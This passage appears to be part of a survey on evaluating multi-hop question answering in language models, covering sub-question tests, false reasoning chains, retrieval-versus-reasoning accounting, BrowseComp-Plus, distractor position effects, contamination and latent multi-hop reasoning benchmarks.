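Another approach is to ask a model the intermediate questions. To test whether multi-hop systems can also handle the single steps, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA into two sub-questions each. A program proposed the sub-questions and their answers, and people checked them and discarded questions that didn't require two hops.

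To answer one question, a model must find the year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. One model got the year right, both on the full question and on a sub-question that named the film. But when asked which film had Schwarzenegger as the detective, it answered *True Lies*. It had probably found "1999" by looking for the words "Guns N' Roses".

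The three systems in the study failed at least one sub-question in 49.8% to 60.4% of the cases where they had answered the full question correctly. Most often they missed the first step and got the second one right, as one would expect from a model that skips the bridge entity. Some failures were only differences in wording, such as "City of Angels" without "(film)" after it. With a looser scoring rule, the range falls to between 38% and 49%.

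Later studies repeated the test on large language models. The table gives the share of correct answers for which the model failed at least one sub-question.

| Model | Study | Failed a sub-question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | Tang and colleagues | 60% | Exact match |
| DecompRC | Tang and colleagues | 50% | Exact match |
| CogQA | Tang and colleagues | 50% | Exact match |
| Llama-2-13B | Bhuiya and colleagues | 21% | F1 above 0.5 |

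The more generous scoring accounts for part of the difference. Llama-2-13B also got some full questions wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly. This happened on 25% of all questions, compared with 3% to 5% for the older systems. Researchers call this failure the *compositionality gap*, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to work from 2023.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, give a reason to doubt that a failed sub-question is good evidence of a shortcut. They first removed every question that their models could answer from only some of the gold documents. On the remaining two-hop questions from HotpotQA, Google's Gemma-3-27B still failed a sub-question for 12% of its correct answers in English. When the documents were not in the question's language, it failed the first step alone for up to 33% of its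 correct answers.

They then measured how much the model had relied on each document by deleting words from the input one by one and recording how the probability of the correct answer changed. Even when the model had failed the first sub-question, the first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and its share was usually larger than when the model had answered every step correctly. Adding distractors on the same topic as the first document also hurt performance more than adding unrelated ones. The model had evidently used the first document even when it could not answer a direct question about it.

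This is partly because they had removed the questions that didn't need the first document. The result still shows that a model can fail a sub-question without having skipped that step. A sub-question is a separate task with its own wording, so a model may fail it for other reasons. Answering both sub-questions correctly also doesn't show that the model took those steps when it answered the full question.

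### What false chains reveal about linking

The false chains that Bhuiya and colleagues used to mislead GPT-4 also provide some evidence that language models link paragraphs. To build a chain, a program changes a detail in the two sub-questions. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program changes "home" to "playoff". GPT-4 then writes one paragraph that places the playoff games in a fictional Maple Leaf Arena and another that gives this arena 4,500 spectators.

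In some of the tests, the added paragraphs came from different false chains and so did not connect to each other. A model that treats paragraphs separately has no reason to find connected ones more misleading. Three of the four language models in this comparison did:

| Model | F1 lost with connected paragraphs | F1 lost with unconnected paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 | 17.0 |
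| Llama-2-70B | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer | 17.6 | 23.3 |

Longformer, an older kind of model that the researchers had trained on HotpotQA, shows the opposite pattern, which fits with matching words. The two columns come from different sets of questions, so small differences mean little, and GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the explanation. But the gap for Llama-2-13B is large. That model answered many questions without the bridge paragraph, yet it seems to have followed links when they were there.

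It is less clear how much of the damage reflects poor reasoning. Five people tried 49 of the altered questions, choosing from four or five options and reading only the relevant sentences. They averaged 70.6%, or 84.6% when the researchers pooled their answers. The researchers concluded that the false chains don't trouble people, but nobody answered the same questions without the false chains, which may have made some questions harder for people too.

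As with the altered documents, a model can reject a false chain because it remembers the correct answer. *CRiT-QA* (2026) addresses this by changing the facts in the correct chain too, so that the remembered answer is wrong. It then adds one false chain per hop, each departing from the correct chain at a different point. In principle, a wrong answer can therefore show where the model left the correct chain.

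### Writing out the chain

Newer models can also write out their whole chain of reasoning for researchers to check. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested nine models on three forms of each of the 2,417 development questions in MuSiQue, a benchmark that records the intended steps for each question.

In the easiest form of the test, the models received the sub-questions with their answers and had to mark which steps depended on which. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, did this almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 98.6 and 99.4. When they also had to answer the sub-questions, GPT-5's answers scored 46.8 F1 and Claude's scored 69.7. GPT-5 mostly cited the right paragraphs, so the wording of its answers may account for part of its low score.

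In the hardest version of the test, the models received only the original question and the paragraphs, and had to find the steps themselves. GPT-5 recovered 81% of the intended links and Claude 89%. Claude's share fell from 92% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions, while the share for Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, fell from 78% to 34%. When Llama was given the steps and made mistakes, it often drew a link straight to the final question instead of an intermediate link.

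*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) also found that a chain of the right length can contain wrong steps. This happened even with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions that required combining separate facts.

### OmanicBench

OmanicBench is the four-hop test set from *Omanic*, with a recorded answer for each step. Its builders began with two-hop questions from MuSiQue and looked up related facts in Wikidata5M, a database of relations between Wikipedia's subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these facts into further steps, at least one of which had to involve mathematics. Ten students then checked the facts, the calculations and the logic.

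One question concerns the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida*. It asks which party there was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. The steps are:

1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven.
4. The Irish party founded in 1933, 35 years before 1968, is Fine Gael.

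The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, all parties in Ireland, so a model can work out the country from them and skip the first two steps. The builders asked the checkers to watch for such leaks, but this one appears in their own worked example.

Scores rose sharply when models could reason step by step before answering:

| Model | Options, direct answer | Options, step by step | No options, step by step (exact match) |
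|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.0% | 76.7% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.4% | 77.0% | 39.8% |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The much lower scores without options are partly due to answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often put its answer inside a long explanation, where the scoring program couldn't find it.

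Researchers can use the recorded steps to separate missing knowledge from failures to combine facts. Models that could correctly answer all four sub-questions still got only about 60% of the full questions right when they had to answer directly. Step-by-step reasoning added 21.9 percentage points. This gain shrank with each fact a model lacked and disappeared when it lacked three.

*Omanic* also reports that errors build up along the chain. Models answering directly got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own earlier answers, and 28.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct ones. Earlier mistakes therefore added 4.7 percentage points, and most of the errors came from the difficulty of the fourth step itself.

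OmanicBench's published prompts ask for an answer without supplying any documents, so the benchmark mainly tests whether models can combine facts they remember. A high score would not show that they can link paragraphs they are given.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A correct chain is evidence that a model linked its sources only if the model used the chain to reach its answer. The model might instead reach the answer some other way and then write steps that fit. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the chains in their study as model output, not as a record of the model's hidden reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers.

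One way to check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for this. Let *r* be the written reasoning, *r*<sup>(*i*)</sup> the same reasoning with step *i* altered, and *a* the original answer. The influence of the step is

$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where *q* is the question. If the model is just as likely to give its original answer after the change, the step made no difference. In the India example, a researcher could change "the Cold War began in 1947" to "the Cold War began in 1960". A model that still answers "India" with the same confidence did not need the date it had written down.

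Memory can interfere with this test too, since a model may ignore the altered step and answer from what it already learned. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions about made-up entities with invented names. The model has to find every fact in the supplied text and state each step before it answers. For each hop, the researchers prepare an alternative fact that leads to a different final answer. They then alter the model's internal activity at that step and check whether the model switches to that answer. As a control, they make the same change at a random place elsewhere in the text, which guards against mistaking general disruption for an effect of the step.

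## How much of the score the search step decides

Most of the tests described so far give the model the evidence. In the open setting, a wrong answer may only mean that the search missed the right page. To measure how much of the score depends on the search, researchers compare a model's score on the pages the search finds with its score on the gold evidence.

### Why one search misses the second page

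"Which county does Lloyd Dane's birthplace belong to?" is a two-hop question from MuSiQue. Dane was from Eldon, Missouri, according to his Wikipedia page. Eldon, the bridge entity, is in Miller County, according to its own page.

A search that uses the question as its query will probably find Dane's page because it contains his name. But the question doesn't mention Eldon, so the only word that could help find Eldon's page is "county", which also appears on thousands of other pages. Comparing vectors instead of words doesn't solve this, since a description of a small city in Missouri is not especially close in meaning to a question about Lloyd Dane.

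Min and colleagues had the same trouble with the bonobo question. It names only the nature reserve, and their search of Wikipedia missed the bonobo paragraph. Across HotpotQA, retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of 10 raised their one-paragraph model's score only from 38.40 to 39.12 F1. When they added the gold paragraphs to the 500, the score rose to 53.12.

This model can't link paragraphs, so the extra 14 points come from giving it the right paragraphs. With the gold paragraphs and only eight distractors, the model scored 67.08, another 14 points above 53.12. The hundreds of irrelevant paragraphs therefore lower the score about as much as the missing gold ones do.

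A search is more likely to miss at least one page when a question needs more of them. If a search found each page 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would find both pages for 64% of two-hop questions and all four pages for 41% of four-hop questions.

### Searching more than once

The simplest systems search once and then read. A second kind sends several queries, for example by splitting the question in advance into "Where was Lloyd Dane born?" and "Which county is that place in?" This helps find Dane's birthplace, but the second query still doesn't include its name, Eldon.

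A third kind uses the model's own intermediate answers to guide the search:

1. The model searches for Lloyd Dane and reads his page.
2. It writes down that he came from Eldon, Missouri.
3. It searches for the county that Eldon is in.
4. It reads Eldon's page and answers "Miller County".

Ji and colleagues trace this approach to prompting methods such as ReAct (2022) and IRCoT (2023). Such a system also needs a rule for when to stop searching, because stopping too early misses evidence and continuing too long brings in distractors and raises costs. Many systems limit the number of searches. Others stop when the model's confidence is high enough, or when a second model judges the evidence sufficient.

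Several studies that Ji and colleagues reviewed report higher scores with repeated search. The studies used different models, search engines and budgets, so the survey does not conclude that repeated search caused the gains. A comparison within one study is more informative.

Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* using FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. One question is who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor. A system has to find the year of DiCaprio's award and subtract sixteen before it can look up the other winner.

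The search engine used BM25, a word-matching method similar to tf-idf. In the repeated version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five queries in each of five rounds, based on the question and the articles collected so far, and a program added the best matches for each query to its prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged whether the answers were correct, matching human judges 96% of the time.

| What Gemini 1.5 Pro received | Accuracy |
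|---|---|
| No articles | 40.8% |
| Two articles from one search | 45.2% |
| Four articles from one search | 47.4% |
| Articles from repeated searches, best version | 66% |
| All the gold articles | 72.9% |

At first, repeated search reached only about 52% accuracy, with two articles per query and no advice on planning. The model kept writing similar queries and did not recover once it had started in the wrong direction.

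The best version gave the model examples of good query sequences, along with instructions not to repeat itself and to think step by step. It also retrieved ten articles per query instead of two, which raised the maximum per question from 50 to 250. Some of the improvement may therefore come from retrieving more articles, not from better planning.

### An accounting formula

A simple formula splits a system's accuracy into a part with complete evidence and a part without it:

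$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot b$$

Here *r* is the share of questions for which the search finds all the gold evidence, *a* is the accuracy on those questions, and *b* is the accuracy on the rest.

A hypothetical system finds all the evidence for 60% of the questions. It answers 85% of those questions correctly and 30% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.63.

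| Change | *r* | *a* | *b* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Better search | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Better use of the evidence | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Better search raises the score by 11 points here, from 0.63 to 0.74. Better use of the evidence raises it by 6, even though this change removes two thirds of the errors that the model makes with complete evidence. Someone who saw only the rise from 0.63 to 0.74 could easily mistake it for an improvement in reasoning.

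*b* is how often a system succeeds without the evidence the question is supposed to require. If every question needed all its gold evidence, *b* would be close to the success rate of guessing. A higher value can come from memory, from shortcuts that need only some of the evidence, or from other pages that contain the missing fact. A closed-book test helps separate memory from the other two causes.

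In practice *b* is often high. The models tested in *Sufficient Context* answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the supplied text was insufficient. The paper attributes most of this to memory, since the models also answered many questions without any text. In some other cases, the incomplete text filled a gap in the model's knowledge.

The FRAMES results also give a rough estimate of *b*. The four articles from a single search included, on average, only 15% of the gold articles. If this is an average over questions, the search found all the gold articles for at most 15% of questions. Even if Gemini answered all of those correctly, it must have answered at least 38% of the rest correctly to reach 47.4% overall. Most of its correct answers therefore came from questions with incomplete evidence.

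The formula always holds for a finished test, but it does not predict what a better search would achieve. Questions that are hard to search for may also be hard to answer. Suppose the better search in the example finds evidence for another 20% of the questions, but the model answers only 55% of these harder questions correctly. Accuracy then rises to 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.68, not 0.74. A new search engine can also change *a* by returning more or fewer misleading pages along with the right ones.

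### Giving the model the gold evidence

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by running the same questions twice, once with the pages the search found and once with the gold evidence. On FRAMES, switching to the gold articles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 47.4% to 72.9%. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gained more, rising from 31.5% to 66.5%.

A better search would not fix the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro still made when it was given the gold articles. About 80% of these errors were on questions that involved calculation, tables or a final conversion, such as writing a year in Roman numerals.

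Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a ratio that also allows for what a model can answer without any evidence:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{search}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

The three scores come from running the same model on the same questions with retrieved evidence, no evidence and gold evidence. If two systems both score 0.60 with retrieved evidence, but one scores 0.10 without evidence and the other 0.50, retrieval helped the first far more.

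On FRAMES, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the gold articles raised its score from 40.8 to 72.9. A single search with four articles raised it to 47.4, which is about 21% of that gain, or (47.4 − 40.8)/(72.9 − 40.8). The best repeated search achieved 79% of the gain.

Xia warns that gold evidence is not an upper limit, because it may leave out neighbouring text that helps. Repeated search did better than the gold articles on FRAMES questions that involve calculation. The ratio also describes a whole group of questions, so it does not show how a model reached any particular answer.

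Xia tested five open-weight models on adapted versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The models did better when given all the supplied passages than when given only the ones a search selected. Stronger search methods narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result. So even with a small set of passages, selecting among them can hurt more by dropping evidence than it helps by removing distractors.

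### BrowseComp-Plus

Most of these comparisons use small or older models. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests stronger models on much harder questions. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching of the live web. Web pages and search engines change, so two research groups that use the live web never run quite the same test.

The researchers therefore built a fixed collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting web pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue, and looked for more pages when they did not. 830 questions passed. The collection has 100,195 documents, including distractors from further web searches and an average of 6.1 gold evidence documents per question. The documents come from the web in general, not only Wikipedia.

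The researchers ran the same models with two search engines, one based on BM25 and one on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They also gave two of the models the gold evidence.

| Model | Word matching | Vector search | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | |

Replacing only the search engine more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy. When given the gold evidence, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly, although it is not a reasoning model. Its lead over Qwen3-32B was only 10 points in that test, compared with 25 when both used vector search. Comparing the two models by their search scores would therefore exaggerate the difference in how well they use evidence.

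Finding documents explains only part of the gap between 35.4% and 93.5%. In the main test, the search returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, and the documents average more than 5,000 words. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The gold evidence apparently consisted of whole documents, since it exceeded Qwen3-32B's input limit on 50 questions. The students had also removed questions that the documents did not fully support, which makes high scores with gold evidence more likely.

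The size of the collection mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with vector search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with word matching. They attribute the rise to better estimates of which words are rare.

Later groups have built variants, and *CORE* (2026) uses two of them. One has 553 million documents. The other, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, has 232 questions and a 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia. It has only 388 pairs of a question and a relevant page, so at least 76 questions have a single relevant page. For each of those, one successful search can supply all the marked evidence.

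On some benchmarks, better search alone can't raise the score very far, because models still make many mistakes when they are given the right evidence. In *M³-VQA* (2026), which asks about images linked to Wikipedia pages, the best model reached only 58.7% even with the exact sentences that support the answer. *DocScope* (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.4 first the right pages of a long document, then the right regions of each page, and finally the facts in those regions. Extracting the facts was the main difficulty.

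### When the evidence is there but the model overlooks it

Finding all the evidence among other text differs from receiving only the gold evidence. In *RECON* (2026), which tests how well AI agents combine entries from a long history, systems answered about four in five questions incorrectly even when the search had found every necessary entry. Such errors lower *a*, but the model could have either overlooked an entry or failed to combine the entries.

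Zhang, Meng and Collier tried to separate these two failures in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (ACL 2026). They gave models 18 documents, two of them gold, and varied the positions of the gold ones. The questions came from MuSiQue and NeoQA, the benchmark of invented news.

The position of the gold documents had a large effect on accuracy on MuSiQue. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of the questions correctly when both gold documents were among the first six, and 18.7% when both were among the middle six. With one document in each group, it scored 21.5%, below the midpoint of about 24%. The researchers call this the *weakest-link effect*, because the document that the model is most likely to overlook limits accuracy on the whole question. The distance between two documents in the same group of six made little difference.

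Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that named the two gold documents. When these were among the last six of the 18 documents, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by between 4.8 and 11.5 points, depending on the model. The models had evidently been able to answer some of these questions but had overlooked the evidence. Because the added sentence also narrows the choice to two documents, it may make them easier to combine. The researchers therefore treat the gain as an upper estimate of the accuracy lost by overlooking evidence.

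Removing the distractors altogether helped more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5% on MuSiQue with only the gold documents and an average of 23.3% with all 18 documents. Even 40.5% is low, partly because of exact-match scoring. The researchers estimate that looser scoring would add 8 to 15 points.

A model that reasoned at length before answering was much less sensitive to distractors. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B in "thinking" mode matched or exceeded its gold-only accuracy with all 18 documents in the prompt. They suggest that the distractors may have led it to check its work more carefully. On NeoQA, it generated about six times as much text in this mode as without it.

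This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model. Results in an appendix show that the model still lost some accuracy to distractors on MuSiQue, so the match seems to apply mainly to NeoQA, where models choose from a list of answers. The study tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

The researchers also removed all the documents, and accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero. They conclude that the models relied on the documents rather than memory. However, the prompt told the models to use only the documents and to mark a question unanswerable if the documents did not contain the answer. A model that follows these instructions scores zero no matter how much it remembers. The value of *b* depends on whether the prompt allows a model to answer from memory, so two studies with different prompts may report very different values for the same model.

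Two search engines that return the same pages in a different order have the same *r*, but because of the weakest-link effect, *a* can be higher for the one that places the gold evidence where the model is likely to use it.

### Grading search and reasoning separately

Researchers can also sort the questions by difficulty instead of changing the evidence. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025) sorts them by the number of hops and by how hard the evidence is to find. Its questions come from news articles published between July 2024 and April 2025, after the tested models' training data ended, which limits how much the models can answer from memory.

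They measure search difficulty with vectors. Let *s*(*q*, *c*) be the similarity between question *q* and a necessary passage *c*. The difficulty is

$$D(q) = 1 - \min_{c} s(q, c)$$

The formula uses only the least similar passage, because missing even one passage can make the question unanswerable. For the Lloyd Dane question, that is probably the passage about Eldon. If Dane's page had a similarity of 0.8 and Eldon's page 0.3, the difficulty would be 0.7.

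The researchers sorted the questions into a grid by number of hops (two to five) and four levels of search difficulty. They retrieved ten passages for each question and recorded how often the models answered incorrectly. OpenAI's o1-mini got 24% of the sports questions wrong in the easiest cell and 57% in the hardest. On health questions, its error rate rose from 22% to 64%.

The similarity of the least similar necessary passage predicted errors better than the average similarity of all the necessary passages. Its correlation with accuracy, averaged across three models, was 0.68 in sports and 0.84 in health, compared with 0.43 and 0.38 for the average similarity. These correlations are rough because each compares only four groups of questions at a given number of hops, but they fit the idea that the hardest page to find often decides whether a system can answer.

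The grid does not completely separate search from reasoning. A five-hop question usually needs more facts than a two-hop question, but the search returns ten passages for both, so more hops make it harder to find all the facts and harder to combine them. Running the same questions with gold evidence would show how much of the effect of hop count remains without the search step.

The hop count can also overstate how much reasoning a question requires. One of the two-hop questions asks what the persistence of human cases of bird flu (H5N1) indicates about how deadly the virus is. The question already names H5N1, the link between the two underlying facts, so a search can go straight to the second.

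### Is choosing the next search a form of reasoning?

Under the accounting formula, everything before the final answer counts as search. But in a guided search, the model chooses the queries. To search for Eldon, it has to read Dane's page, recognise the relevant fact and see what is still missing. It uses one piece of evidence to select another, which is what disconnected reasoning lacks. On this view, a high *r* may itself be a sign of reasoning.

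BrowseComp-Plus provides good evidence for this view. A vector search using the whole question as a single query returned 47.7% of the gold evidence in its first 100 results. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with the same search engine, received five results each time (about 109 in total, including repeats), and found 79.0% of the gold evidence. The difference was far larger with word matching, the weaker search engine. The single query found 4.7% and GPT-5's searches found 61.7%, so the model's choice of queries accounts for most of what word matching found.

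How often a model searches explains some of the differences between models. Qwen3-32B made less than one search per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting and 24 at its highest, and its accuracy with vector search rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. o3 also made 24 searches per question, but it found 73% of the gold evidence, compared with 49% for gpt-oss-20B at its highest setting, and its accuracy was nearly twice as high. The quality of the queries evidently matters too, though the comparison may favour o3 because it had helped to find the gold evidence.

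Training can also improve results when the search engine stays the same. *ORBIT* (2026) compares three trained search agents that use the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and receive three passages per search. Their average exact match ranges from 38.1% to 44.9%. In *CAFE* (2026), training raised a small model's exact match on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%. Training could have produced these gains by improving the models' queries, but also by teaching them to read more carefully or to give answers in the expected form.

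A more direct approach is to supply one part of the search process at a time. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) does this with questions about a retailer's databases and documents. With all the gold evidence, the system answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so reading was not the problem. Telling it which data source to search at each step helped, but giving it the correct plan or intermediate answers usually helped more. With only the gold-evidence comparison, all these failures would have looked like search failures, although many came from planning the steps or carrying an answer from one step to the next.

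A gold-evidence test measures how well a model reads and combines the passages it is given, but the model doesn't have to work out what to look for. The results can make a benchmark seem to test only retrieval when part of the reasoning happens during the search.

Not every successful search involves reasoning. A better search engine raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 points, and some questions state which facts to look up and in what order. A model may also remember the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that leads to the final one. For example, a model that already knows Lloyd Dane was born in Eldon can search for Eldon without opening Dane's page.

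## When the model already knows the answer

A model that knows Lloyd Dane came from Eldon can skip a search, and one that also knows which county Eldon is in needs no search at all. Language models pick up such facts in training, where they learn to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens, training lowers the sum

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

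where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a page places the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi, the sum falls when the model makes "Delhi" more likely after the preceding words. A model that has met a fact often enough can later give it as an answer, with no document in front of it. Wikipedia is a standard part of the training text, so the gold evidence for HotpotQA and similar benchmarks is usually text that the model has already trained on.

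A model can answer a question correctly from memory in three ways. Its training data may have included the question and its answer. It may recall only the final fact, such as the location of the Oberoi Group's head office, and ignore the rest of the question. Or it may recall every fact and combine them, which skips the search but still requires some of the reasoning the question was meant to test. A closed-book score does not distinguish between these cases, or between them and lucky guesses.

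### Has the model seen the question?

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions or the material behind them. This can easily happen by accident with public benchmarks, since their questions and answers have been on the web for years. MuSiQue was designed to block shortcuts, but *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points out that any fixed set of questions remains open to contamination. Developers of search models also routinely train on the datasets in BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests that includes HotpotQA, so the search engine may have been trained on the benchmark too.

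Few companies publish their training data, so researchers test for contamination indirectly, for example by hiding part of a question and asking the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied this test to 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4o restored a hidden word exactly 62.1% of the time and a hidden answer option 15.6% of the time. Restoring an option is stronger evidence of contamination, since a reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. When the researchers reworded the questions to refer to things only indirectly, the average accuracy of six models fell by 20 percentage points in law and in ethics, although indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand.

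*KMMMU* (2026), a paper on a Korean exam benchmark, tested three models for memorization by asking them to continue questions from their opening words. It found no strong evidence of memorization, but GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Pro refused most of the time, and a refusal does not show whether a model has memorized the text. Neither study used Wikipedia-based questions.

### Scores without search

On HotpotQA, a system can get most of its score from memory. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a language model answered 67% of the questions correctly without any documents, compared with 86% for the full system with search. The same model scored close to zero on questions about company finances from another benchmark, LOONG. In the test by Jenkins and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash also got more than two thirds of its HotpotQA score without searching.

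Scores are much lower on MuSiQue, even with search. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) had GPT-4o-mini search each benchmark's full collection of passages. With IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, the model's exact match was 52.0% on HotpotQA but only 24.4% on MuSiQue. A method that splits a question into parts only when the retrieved passages fail to answer it raised these scores to 57.4% and 37.4%. It is less clear how much a model could score on MuSiQue from memory. Zhang and colleagues found near-zero accuracy without documents, but their prompt told the models to use only the documents, so this result does not settle the question.

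*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has results for smaller models, including Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Scores in the table are comparable only within each row, because the studies used different scoring rules.

| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 | 57.2 |
| HotpotQA | Model in *From Crawled to Published* | 67 | 86 |
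| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 30.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Search greatly changed Llama-3.2-1B's scores on individual question types in 2WikiMultiHopQA, although its overall score was the same with and without search. Search raised the model's score on questions that follow a chain of facts from 3.7 to 8.3, but lowered its score on comparisons from 43.0 to 30.0.

A comparison question usually has two possible answers, so a score of 43.0 is no better than guessing, and most of this model's closed-book points don't show that it remembers the answers. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also scores much higher on HotpotQA's comparison questions (61.7) than on its bridge questions (14.0). A closed-book score on a benchmark with many comparison questions can therefore overstate what a model remembers, and its score on bridge questions is a better guide.

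### An audit of older benchmarks

*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for search agents, reports that models can frequently answer supposedly multi-hop questions in the older datasets it examined from memory, or in fewer steps than their labels indicate. It gives worked examples but doesn't count how often this happens, and its HotpotQA example concerns the number of steps, not memory.

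One question asks which White House chief of staff, born in 1950, took office when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. The model planned three searches, and the first found Duke's page, which records that she became acting secretary on July 31, 2017, when John F. Kelly became chief of staff. The model stopped there and answered correctly. This question has redundant evidence, as the Kaiser Ventures question does, and the model needed a document to find it.

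One MuSiQue question asks for the spouse of the performer of *Green*, an album by Steve Hillage. The intended answer is Miquette Giraudy, but the passage about Giraudy calls Hillage her partner and does not mention the album. You et al. report that their search tool could not retrieve the link. A model that already knows about the couple can answer anyway, so gaps in the gold evidence favor models that remember more.

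The audit is therefore weaker evidence for the claim about memory than the closed-book scores are. It does provide another reason why more knowledge might raise a model's score even when the model searches.

### Combining remembered facts

*PAIRS* (2025) gives a simple example of a model combining facts from memory. Asked to compare two people's dates of birth, the model writes down both dates without searching and correctly answers "Am Rong". When a model answers without writing down the intermediate facts, it may have combined them internally, or the subject and the answer may simply have appeared together in its training data.

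*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed to separate multi-step reasoning from shortcuts. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to recall 1984 and then the United States. But it could answer correctly because Johansson's name often appears near "United States", or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

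To keep models from relying on an association between name and answer, the researchers started with about 100,000 questions made from Wikidata, a database of facts. They searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also avoided names that reveal the bridge entity, such as "University of Washington" in a question that depends on the university's country. This left 7,232 questions, which they named SOCRATES.

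To catch guesses, they gave each model versions of the question with words missing. One version of the Johansson question has only "the person" in place of her name, and another leaves out the birth altogether. If a model answered both the full question and one of these versions correctly, they excluded the question for that model. They also told the models to fill in the answer directly, and excluded replies that wrote out the year or listed several candidates.

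On the remaining questions, they measured

$$\text{composability} = \frac{\text{both facts known and full question correct}}{\text{both facts known}}$$

The ratio does not penalize a model for lacking one of the facts, so it measures how well the model combines the facts it knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8%.

The kind of bridge entity made a large difference:

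| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% |

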